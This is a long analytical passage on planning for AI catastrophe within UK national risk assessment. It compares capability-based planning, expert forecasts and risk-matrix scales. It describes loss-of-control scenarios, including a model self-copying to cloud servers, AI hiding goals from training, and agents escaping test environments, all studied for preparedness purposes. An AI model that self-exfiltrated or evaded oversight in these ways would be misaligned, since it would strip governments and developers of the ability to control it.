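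These works are about poverty, natural hazards and the practice of disaster research, so applying them to AI is an inference, but a reasonable one. An entry for an escaped AI system would add another dramatic hazard to a list that already contains little about why some people suffer more than others. *Democratising Risk* makes a similar criticism of existential risk research, arguing that the field's simplistic models, built around individual threats, depart from best practice in disaster risk reduction. The chapter also warns of high "response risk", the danger that a response itself does harm.

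When climate researchers called for more work on worst-case warming, including the possibility of human extinction, Kelman himself described the call as "apt" in *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022), but he complained that they had overlooked decades of earlier work on disasters and unlikely extremes. The UN disaster office also commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review of existential risk, so at least part of the disaster field considers the subject worth studying.

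The more an AI entry costs, the more it could displace work on other hazards. Writing one scenario and reviewing it every year or two would take little from flood defences. A large new programme could take much more, particularly if ministers paid for it from the existing resilience budget. Pielke notes that disaster losses have grown more slowly than global wealth, but warns that this progress will continue only with constant attention. Ministers who fund AI preparedness should therefore say where the money comes from.

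Money for AI preparedness could also help with familiar disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that governments are widely thought to underinvest in preventing pandemics and other threats to civilisation, and that it would be good if worries about AI made them act. But money spent on testing AI models for hidden goals would not help people whose homes flood.

This is the only one of the four arguments that can count against any AI entry, however modest and whoever owns it. If the budget is fixed and the entry takes money from people in immediate danger, better drafting will not solve the problem. The criticism of hazard-centred planning, by contrast, applies just as much to the existing entries for floods and storms. Officials could meet part of it by expanding the draft entry's row on exposure and vulnerability. Kelman's letter recommends older research on "normal accidents", the theory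 that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. An entry based on that work would identify the communities that have no alternative if services that depend on AI agents stop.

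## The case for planning by response capability instead of likelihood

In capability-based planning, officials imagine many different emergencies, work out what the government would have to do in each, and build the abilities that many of them require. They don't start by judging how likely a catastrophe is, although people arguing for or against an AI entry mostly assume that officials must do so before deciding how to prepare.

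Pandemics show why planning by response capability might help. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was caused by a different virus. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the response failed because the plans did not anticipate people spreading the virus without symptoms. According to the Cabinet Office, the UK's approach now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials who can interrupt each route do not have to predict which disease will come next.

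The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers today. Without estimating how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would use to have the servers shut down.

### Planning without the odds

*Rethinking Defense Planning*, by the RAND analyst Paul Davis (2007), describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which people can't calculate the risk because they know neither how outcomes come about nor how likely they are. They may also disagree about which outcomes matter most. AI fits this description well, since experts disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is and how one would happen.

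One method for such cases is robust decision making. Planners test a plan against a wide range of plausible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and try to fix it. They want a plan that works acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions the US military should buy.

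US defence planners adopted this approach after repeatedly preparing for the wrong war. During the Cold War they were preoccupied with a Soviet invasion through the Fulda Gap in Germany. Around 2000 they favoured scenarios that air power could win, and many wanted to cut the army by another 20%. A few years later the United States was expanding its ground forces and rushing to buy heavy armoured vehicles for Iraq. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) faulted the older method more for relying on single scenarios than for focusing on particular threats.

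*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) describes how to plan by capability instead of likelihood. Planners first list varied conflicts, then pick out difficult operations that many of them share. One such operation is stopping an invading army within about 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders need working command and intelligence systems almost immediately, whoever the invader is.

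*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) describes how flood planners in London and the Netherlands prepare for sea level rise when nobody knows how far the sea will rise this century. They work out how much rise would leave a storm barrier below its safety standard, list the options for that moment, and arrange them into alternative routes. They then follow one route and watch for signs that they should switch.

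The Dutch government's Delta Programme has a permanent monitoring group. According to the programme's *Adaptive delta management*, experts from national research institutes track eight indicators and report every year, and officials review the whole strategy every six years. In 2019 the responsible minister started a research programme on sea level rise in response to a signal that it might be accelerating.

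Bloemen and colleagues worked on the two flood programmes, so they are not neutral judges. They found that the method helped officials agree on long-term plans and keep options open. But they reported that it was hard to detect a turning point early enough, because water levels vary so much naturally, and hard to keep local authorities and businesses committed. AI would probably be harder to monitor than sea level, which rises over decades and can be measured with gauges. A new model can change attackers' capabilities within months.

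These planners all still considered likelihood, but they refused to plan only for the most likely future. The flood planners recommended a route by comparing the costs and benefits of each one under the most likely rate of change. Davis also accepts that some conflicts are far more likely than others.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and four colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, published their version for AI in August 2026. They chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no axes.

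| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI been improving itself in a repeating cycle? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI take the decisive action without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? |
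| AI and cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Does the AI take the decisive action without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe when several fitted. With eight for each of four classes, the library should contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team wanted variety, so likelihood did not affect which scenarios they included.

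The team then listed 65 capabilities, each written as an action on a target. "Contain × compute", for example, means that the government can cut off the computing power an AI system is using. Raters judge every capability in every scenario on three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it does not, the rater leaves the other criteria blank.
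- **Deployable:** a competent government could improvise the capability in time. If it could not, it must build the capability beforehand.
- **Necessary:** nothing could realistically replace the capability, and the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1, for no noticeable difference, to 3, for changing the course of the crisis.
- **Side effects:** from 1, for money and effort only, to 3, for harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were barely in danger.

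In a hypothetical incident, one company's unreleased model rents servers from two cloud companies and copies itself onto them. The developer finds out on day 3 and tells the government. On day 6 the copies are still on the same servers. By day 8 they have spread to thirty companies in ten countries, and hospital computer systems are failing. The capability to rate is "contain × compute".

The rater first decides when the government would use the capability. This is the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. On day 0 the need exists, but nobody in government knows about it. On day 3 all three conditions hold, so the rater imagines the government shutting down the servers then.

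That would stop nearly all the copies, so effectiveness is rated 3. No other measure would stop a running copy, so the capability is necessary. The cloud companies' other customers would lose service for a while, so side effects are rated 2. For the deployable gate, the rater looks at the last moment before the action becomes less effective or more harmful, which here is day 6. A government that had to find a legal power and negotiate with both companies from scratch would probably miss that deadline, so the capability fails the gate and the government needs to prepare it in advance.

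Ministers can then apply whichever decision rule matches their priorities. The team also grades each scenario's severity as national, global catastrophic or existential, and it grades the invented scenario as national.

| Decision rule | What a capability needs to pass | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, side effects of 1 or 2 | Passes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of 1 or 2 | Passes |
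| Do no harm | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, side effects of 1 | Fails, because other customers lose service |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of 2 or 3 | Passes |
| Worst case only | Necessary, effectiveness of 2 or 3, existential scenario | Fails, because the emergency is national |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes:

Score = scenarios in which the capability passes ÷ all scenarios

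If "contain × compute" passed the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 0.5. Calculating this score doesn't require estimating how likely any scenario is.

### The pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked near the top under almost every rule. They suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start work before its ministers agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much risk to accept.

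The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored just 0.04, equivalent to about one scenario in 28. The ability to contain AI systems already in use scored 0.32, or about nine in 28. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but to resolve the crisis in very few. A government that followed only the no-regret ranking could therefore become very good at coordination and still have no way to switch off AI systems.

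Loss of control looked especially demanding, because some of its scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. The team concludes that a government with only some of these "may effectively hold nothing". Even if each of the twelve had an independent 90% chance of working, all twelve would work only about 28% of the time.

Governments were also least able to improvise in the scenarios involving loss of control and concentration of power. The team measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those a government could put together in time. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattack. This is plausible because health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, while few officials have had to contain an AI system.

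These numbers are very weak evidence. The team chose the scenarios and capabilities and assigned the ratings itself, and no capability had more than two ratings. Any of the 52 unrated capabilities might outrank the 13 rated ones. Many of these actions are new to governments, so the effectiveness ratings are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this and treat the numbers as illustrations.

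The agreement between rules is also weak evidence, because their conditions overlap. Any capability that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" in a scenario also passes "no regret" in that scenario, and any that passes "worst case only" also passes "load-bearing", so the rankings will tend to be similar. The pilot shows that a small team can carry out the procedure. It is not known whether independent experts would produce similar ratings, and finding out would take a lot of work, since 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 combinations.

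### Capability planning in government

Governments already plan this way for other emergencies. After the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, US officials used 15 scenarios to work out what the country had to be able to do. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) sets out the resulting 37 capabilities, such as evacuating people, distributing medicine on a large scale and managing the dead. Each has tasks, performance measures and named responsibilities. Likelihood still affects the planning, because the list makes the appropriate level of each capability depend on "risk and need".

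The list has since gone out of use. *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of its 37 capabilities to the newer core capabilities in the National Preparedness Goal. US infrastructure policy has also moved towards ranking risks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (March 2025) announced a shift from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one.

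In the UK, the closest equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how prepared the government is. In 2026 officials examined 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, set up a dedicated red team to challenge the findings. A parallel exercise covers local responders' readiness for cyberattacks, telecoms failures, water shortages and other emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues, writing before the government announced in October that it was working on AI incident response, called the national assessment the only active UK route for preparing for acute AI risks.

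In the UK, planning by capability does not yet avoid the dispute over listing AI risks in the national risk assessment. According to the Cabinet Office, officials test the 23 capabilities against the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which reflect only the risks already in that assessment. The government could pass every test for a long power cut without anyone asking whether it can find and shut down an escaped AI system. Planning by capability would avoid the dispute only if officials added AI scenarios to the tests directly. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk assessment method, including whether to consider several scenarios, and plans to make changes from 2027.

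Officials could build those scenarios from published work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds and deliberately gives no likelihoods. It builds the worlds from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. In the mildest world, Slow Burn, progress slows and security measures contain most harm. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, hide goals they acquired in training and have significant control over critical systems. The UK Government has therefore already published a loss-of-control scenario, though in a document about long-term policy.

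The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that departments are supposed to test their plans against all five worlds and look for actions that would help in several. But the descriptions of these worlds do not cover what the government must be able to do in an emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues offer their method to fill that gap. In a first attempt to connect the two, they found that every scenario in their library could occur in at least two of the five worlds, though most could not occur in Slow Burn. This makes the library's scenarios harder to dismiss as outside anything the government has considered, but it does not make them likely.

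### Scenarios, money and weights

Planning by response capability still requires someone to choose scenarios, and that choice can determine which capabilities make the list. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 American planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the capability list towards it. They propose first choosing the axes along which scenarios vary, then writing a scenario for every combination, so that outsiders can see where the bias comes from. They accept that a different team would have chosen different axes.

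The team preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which suits emergency planning but tends to exclude a gradual loss of human control. Taking the more severe scenario for each combination skews the library towards extremes, and the team acknowledges that the library resembles Take-Off more than Slow Burn. The team also instructs raters to assume that the government acts in good faith. This assumption fits poorly with the scenarios about concentration of power, where the government may be the problem.

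Scenario sets also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues think this happened in the United States, where a fixed set from the mid-2000s kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed. They want officials to revisit the AI library at agreed signposts, an idea from *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which developed a water plan for the Rhine Delta. But they do not specify which developments should prompt a government to fund a capability, whereas the Dutch have a standing group that looks for such signs.

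The objection about money is harder to answer, because the method ranks capabilities without showing how much to spend on them. The lowest score for side effects covers any financial cost, so a capability that costs £10 million and one that costs £10 billion can receive identical ratings. A library containing only AI scenarios also doesn't help a minister choose between spending on AI risks and spending on flood defences. Defence planners face a similar problem, which they treat as balancing investments. Davis compares them to a saver who holds shares, bonds and property because no single investment serves every purpose. Balancing investments still takes judgement and some view of which dangers are more likely.

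Mengesha and colleagues reply that the first steps are relatively cheap. A government can name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, and check whether it has working contacts with AI developers, their suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite Chatham House research which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, although they needed them beforehand. Even someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely could support spending this little. The argument gets weaker as the measures get more expensive, and the power to shut down data centres at short notice would cost far more than these first steps.

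Leaving out likelihoods is also a choice. When every scenario counts equally, a capability's score depends on which scenarios are in the library. In a library of 32 scenarios, a capability that helps in all eight biological ones and no others scores 25%. If planners added eight more biological scenarios, it would score 40%, although the danger had not changed. Mengesha and colleagues concede that equal weighting is "a stance and not neutrality", but argue that assigning weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

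Officials can try several sets of weights, since recalculating the scores takes almost no effort once the ratings exist. They could rank the capabilities with equal weights, then with a sceptic's and a pessimist's estimates, and first build those that stay near the top each time. Disagreement about likelihood would then matter only for the capabilities whose rank changed.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) make a broader version of the case in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which appeared on the OECD's AI site in December, after AI agents from several companies had escaped their test environments. They recommended that governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to adapt. Like the AI Futures Project, they argued against waiting for conclusive evidence.

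## How extreme AI risks compare with other hazards in likelihood and scale

The worst AI scenarios are at least as large as anything on a national risk register, but estimates of their likelihood vary widely. In a survey completed in November 2025, AI experts gave several AI dangers roughly a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Under the UK's risk assessment method, the first estimate would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood and the second 1 out of 5. The estimates differ partly because the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

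### RAND's comparison of six hazards

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the US Congress requested, covers AI and five other hazards. It summarises how likely each one is, what it could do and how good the evidence is.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m across: every 100 years. About 300 m: every 100,000 years. About 3,000 m: every 10 million years | From one devastated city to possible human extinction | Geological record of past impacts; telescope observations |
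| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Damage to ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | Clear proof that such eruptions happen; incomplete records and poor knowledge of their global effects |
| Pandemics | No figure; human behaviour makes them likelier | Widespread illness and death; economic and social disruption | Strong for a rise in natural pandemics; weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
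| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions killed directly and billions indirectly; possible extinction | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming is likely; more than 4°C has a chance below 1% | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Good for temperatures in the near term; weaker for later decades and tipping points |
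| AI | "Deeply uncertain"; no figure | Makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse; could destabilise society and leave people disempowered | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues gave yearly frequencies for only two of the six hazards, asteroids and supervolcanoes, so AI is not unusual in lacking one. Their range for nuclear war gives planners almost no guidance, yet UK officials put the likelihood of a nuclear miscalculation between other countries at 1 to 5%. AI differs more from the other hazards in the last column, because the RAND team found little evidence about either the chance of an AI catastrophe or what one would involve. By contrast, physicists know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and doctors have treated the victims of many pandemics.

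The team expected the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay level or fall over the next decade. They expected the other four risks to rise because people are driving them, but they could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change. In their summary, they mention possible human extinction from asteroids and nuclear war, but the worst outcome they name for AI is disempowerment.

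The incidents with AI agents in 2026 make the early steps of a loss of control less hypothetical than they were in 2024. None came close to a catastrophe, so they cannot be used to estimate how often one would occur.

The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), covers health threats over the next five years. The agency put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. The UK Government's 2026 guide gives its pandemic scenario a 5 to 25% chance over the same length of time. The two may describe pandemics of different severity, but government bodies can evidently assign different likelihood bands even to a hazard with a long history.

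In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. In the Cabinet Office's pandemic scenario, 2.5% of cases are fatal. If half of the UK's 69 million people fell ill, about 860,000 would die, a few hundred times the toll at Bhopal. Human extinction would kill about 80 times as many people in the UK as that pandemic, and more than 8 billion worldwide.

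### Why eruptions have a frequency and AI does not

Scientists can estimate the chance of a three-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth even though nobody has seen it happen, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones. In RAND's figures, an asteroid ten times wider is between 100 and 1,000 times rarer. To find the size that would cause a global catastrophe, scientists use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

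Supereruptions leave deposits that geologists can find and date. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of one at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ (0.0067%), a return period of about 15,000 years. The geological record has gaps, but volcanoes work in much the same way now as they did 100,000 years ago, so the frequency of past eruptions is a fair guide to the current risk.

AI has a short record and the process that generates its risks is changing, so past experience says very little about the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the record starts with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a constant chance as high as 53% a year. Even at that rate, four years in a row would pass without a catastrophe 5% of the time.

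Waiting for more data would help less with AI than it does with volcanoes, because the technology keeps changing. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people worry about.

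Human decisions also make AI risk harder to estimate than asteroid risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline for forecasts. Companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product, so capability is unlikely to grow without any safety work.

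### What experts and forecasters have estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The core team included researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

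If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% from misalignment. The estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to about 12% for the first two risks and 9% for misalignment, but no risk fell below 5%.

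An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as privacy or democracy. A $100 billion loss is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. False information that AI spreads by accident scored 12.8%, and it is much easier to imagine that costing $100 billion than killing a million people. The averages do not show which kind of harm participants had in mind.

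Combining the estimates as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn against calculating it this way because catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. For example, an AI-assisted bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

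The choice of participants may also have raised the estimates. Participants specialise in AI risk and did not have to show forecasting skill. Some nominated themselves, which tends to attract people who are already worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk, which would require action to reduce it. UK practice is less clear-cut. The government estimates a 5 to 25% chance of a pandemic with hundreds of thousands of deaths, and it responds by planning for one.

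A second figure that often invites comparison with pandemics comes from an article in The Strategist, which puts the chance of loss of control over AI at 10 to 20% in the five years from September 2025. The estimate is from the article authors' own Australian study, not from the institute that published the article, and it uses a low threshold of ten deaths or more than $20 million in damage. The study's experts gave a higher chance, 40 to 50%, that AI would do at least that much harm by giving people access to dangerous capabilities. If that happened, they expected between 201 and 1,000 deaths, or damage of $2 billion to $20 billion a year, in Australia.

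In late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" estimated the risk of human extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters train in methods that have improved forecasts of events such as elections and wars. The two groups spent months trying to change each other's minds, mostly without success. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and that three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. AI has advanced so much since then that these results are too dated to serve as a current forecast.

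Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, within a factor of ten. But they also cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030, and their own figure for misalignment is about 50 times the top of that range. Their lower threshold for a catastrophe could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this by asking both groups the same question.

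Public statements from late 2026 are even harder to compare. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. In a debate published the same month by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid, self-reinforcing burst of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Christiano put no number on the risk in that remark, and Erdil's estimates are about AI's capabilities rather than the harm it will cause.

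### The dispute over using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events or a reliable theory, and neither exists for extinction from AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

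Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success, a common reason to trust their judgement, cannot show how good they are at estimating very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. The second forecaster then overestimates the risk by a factor of 10,000, but such events happen so rarely that the error hardly affects their score.

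The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart depends on that lowest permitted probability, ε, and on how the judges keep score:

Logarithmic score: about 1/ε⁴ forecasts

Brier score: about 1/ε⁶ forecasts

With ε at 0.01, that means roughly a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second, more than any human forecaster will ever make.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to answer at the high end of their range. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety research. If so, averaging many forecasts would not remove the bias, because the forecasters would share it.

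One reply, also from a comment under the essay, is that the unreliability of risk estimates weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. They partly answer this in a footnote by putting the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom.

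Forecasters also defend numerical estimates because they expose disagreements that words would hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called this a techno-optimistic view, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as a sign that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways, but nobody would have noticed how far Khan's idea of optimism was from the experts' if she hadn't given a number.

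National risk assessments already rely on judgement. UK analysts give a percentage even to attacks that have never happened in the country. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between AI and other events is one of degree, although analysts assessing attacks have intelligence reports and past attacks to work from. But a rule that excluded every estimate not based on frequency would remove many scores from the register.

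In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two. Lohn accepts that subjective expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can ask experts for things other than a probability and use additional tools to handle the uncertainty.

The objection is strongest when someone uses a precise figure to justify a costly measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths, taken at face value, could justify stopping AI development. The objection is weaker when officials use a rough range to decide whether to examine a risk, since they may only need to know whether the risk is probably above or below a low threshold.

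### AI on the UK's likelihood scale

The UK's scale for accidents uses the chance of an event within five years, so an estimate of the chance by 2100 has to be converted. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, is 0.0049% a year (about 1 in 20,000), or about 0.02% over five years. The other rows of this table use the same calculation.

| Estimate | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
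|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 4 |
| The Strategist: loss of control with more than nine deaths or $20 million in damage | 10 to 20% | 4 |
| UK register: pandemic | 5 to 25% | 4 |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts' upper quartile: extinction from AI | 0.8% | 2 |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts' median: extinction from AI | Just under 0.2% | 1 |
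| RAND: supereruption | 0.03% | 1 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median: extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1 |
| Minimum in the older UK method | 0.005% | 1 |
| RAND: asteroid about 300 m across | 0.005% | 1 |
| RAND: asteroid about 3,000 m across | 0.00005% | Below the minimum |

In the second row, loss of control is in the same likelihood band as the next pandemic, but the two scores describe very different events. The Australian threshold of ten deaths falls in the UK's second-lowest impact band for deaths, which starts at 9. The experts judged likely severity separately, but the 10 to 20% estimate would apply to a catastrophe only if nearly every loss of control that killed ten people went on to kill vastly more. If one in ten did, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 to 2%, which scores 3 for likelihood.

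The superforecasters' estimate gets the lowest score but is still about five times the older method's minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year. Any estimate of extinction from AI above roughly 0.08% by 2100 would exceed that minimum, whereas the likelihood of a three-kilometre asteroid impact is below it by a factor of 100. Officials who applied the rule strictly could therefore consider extinction from AI but not from an asteroid.

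The minimum of 1 in 100,000 needs some caution because the 2026 guide has no equivalent and the older document once gives the figure as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. This looks like a slip, since 1 in 100,000 is 0.00001 as a decimal but 0.001% as a percentage.

The superforecasters' estimate is also only five times the minimum, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect an overestimate of that size from a forecaster's record. If the estimate were ten times too high, the actual risk would be about 1 in 200,000 a year, which is below the minimum.

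The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time is also questionable. If half of the AI experts' 3% fell in the decade when developers first built very powerful systems, the chance in any five years of that decade would be about 0.75%, which would raise the score from 1 to 2. The superforecasters' estimate would still be in the lowest band.

### The ceiling on impact

The impact scale has the opposite problem, because it stops too early. In the UK Government's 2025 register, the five bands for deaths are 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The economic cost scale ends at tens of billions of pounds. The 2026 edition appears to keep the same bands, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that a moderate impact still means up to 200 deaths.

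Up to the fourth band, each upper limit is about five times the one before. If the scale continued this way, it would need nine more bands to reach human extinction.

| Event | Deaths | Score on the actual scale | Score if the scale continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical disaster about the size of Bhopal | 4,000 | 5 | 5 |
| The UK's pandemic scenario | 860,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Death of everyone in the UK | 69 million | 5 | 11 |
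| Death of a tenth of humanity | Over 800 million | 5 | 13 |
| Human extinction | Over 8 billion | 5 | 14 |

The matrix's impact scale is adequate for its usual purpose, because a department that already has to plan for overwhelmed hospitals may gain little from knowing whether to expect 20,000 deaths or 50,000. The scale becomes misleading when someone uses the matrix to decide which risks deserve the most attention, since a rare extinction scenario looks less serious than a likelier event that kills 2,000 people.

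Multiplying likelihood by deaths, as Boyd and Wilson do, changes the comparison. Over five years, the pandemic scenario has an expected toll of 43,000 to 216,000 deaths in the UK. The expected toll of extinction by AI is about 17,000 at the superforecasters' estimate and about 135,000 at the AI experts' median, which is well within the range for pandemics. On these figures, a government would have reason to treat the pandemic as the larger risk if it trusted the superforecasters, or to treat the two as similar if it trusted the AI experts. It would have little reason to treat extinction by AI as negligible, unless it agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that both estimates could be far too high.

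### What the reasonable worst case leaves out

A reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely variations of a risk. The Cabinet Office gives no percentage threshold for excluding them, so deciding what to leave out is a matter of judgement.

An impact score in a risk register applies to the scenario officials chose, which can be much milder than the worst accident on record. For example, the 2025 register gives a large toxic release from a British industrial site an impact score of 3, a band whose example toll is 41 to 200 deaths. The toxic release at Bhopal killed many times more people. British sites may well be safer or further from crowded housing, and officials may have good reasons to discount an accident on that scale.

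A more extreme scenario has a higher impact and a lower likelihood, so the risk owner's choice of scenario can change which square of the risk matrix a hazard falls in. The government's chief scientific advisers raised this issue in July 2019. Katharine Hammond (2019), of the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, replied that it should be a priority, along with how to assess risks that depend on one another.

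AI risks are especially hard to compare with other hazards because their severity varies widely and they can make other risks worse. A loss of control over AI might lose a company a day's work, or it could end in extinction. RAND's list of the most serious consequences of AI starts with AI making other catastrophes worse. The older UK method assessed single events and did not score several risks happening together.

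Probabilistic risk assessment tries to cover the whole range of possible outcomes, with their probabilities, instead of a single scenario. Engineers developed it for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, where a disaster usually requires several failures in a row. Analysts list the ways a system could fail and divide each into steps. They then estimate the chance of each step and the harm if the sequence stops there, and show how uncertain each estimate is.

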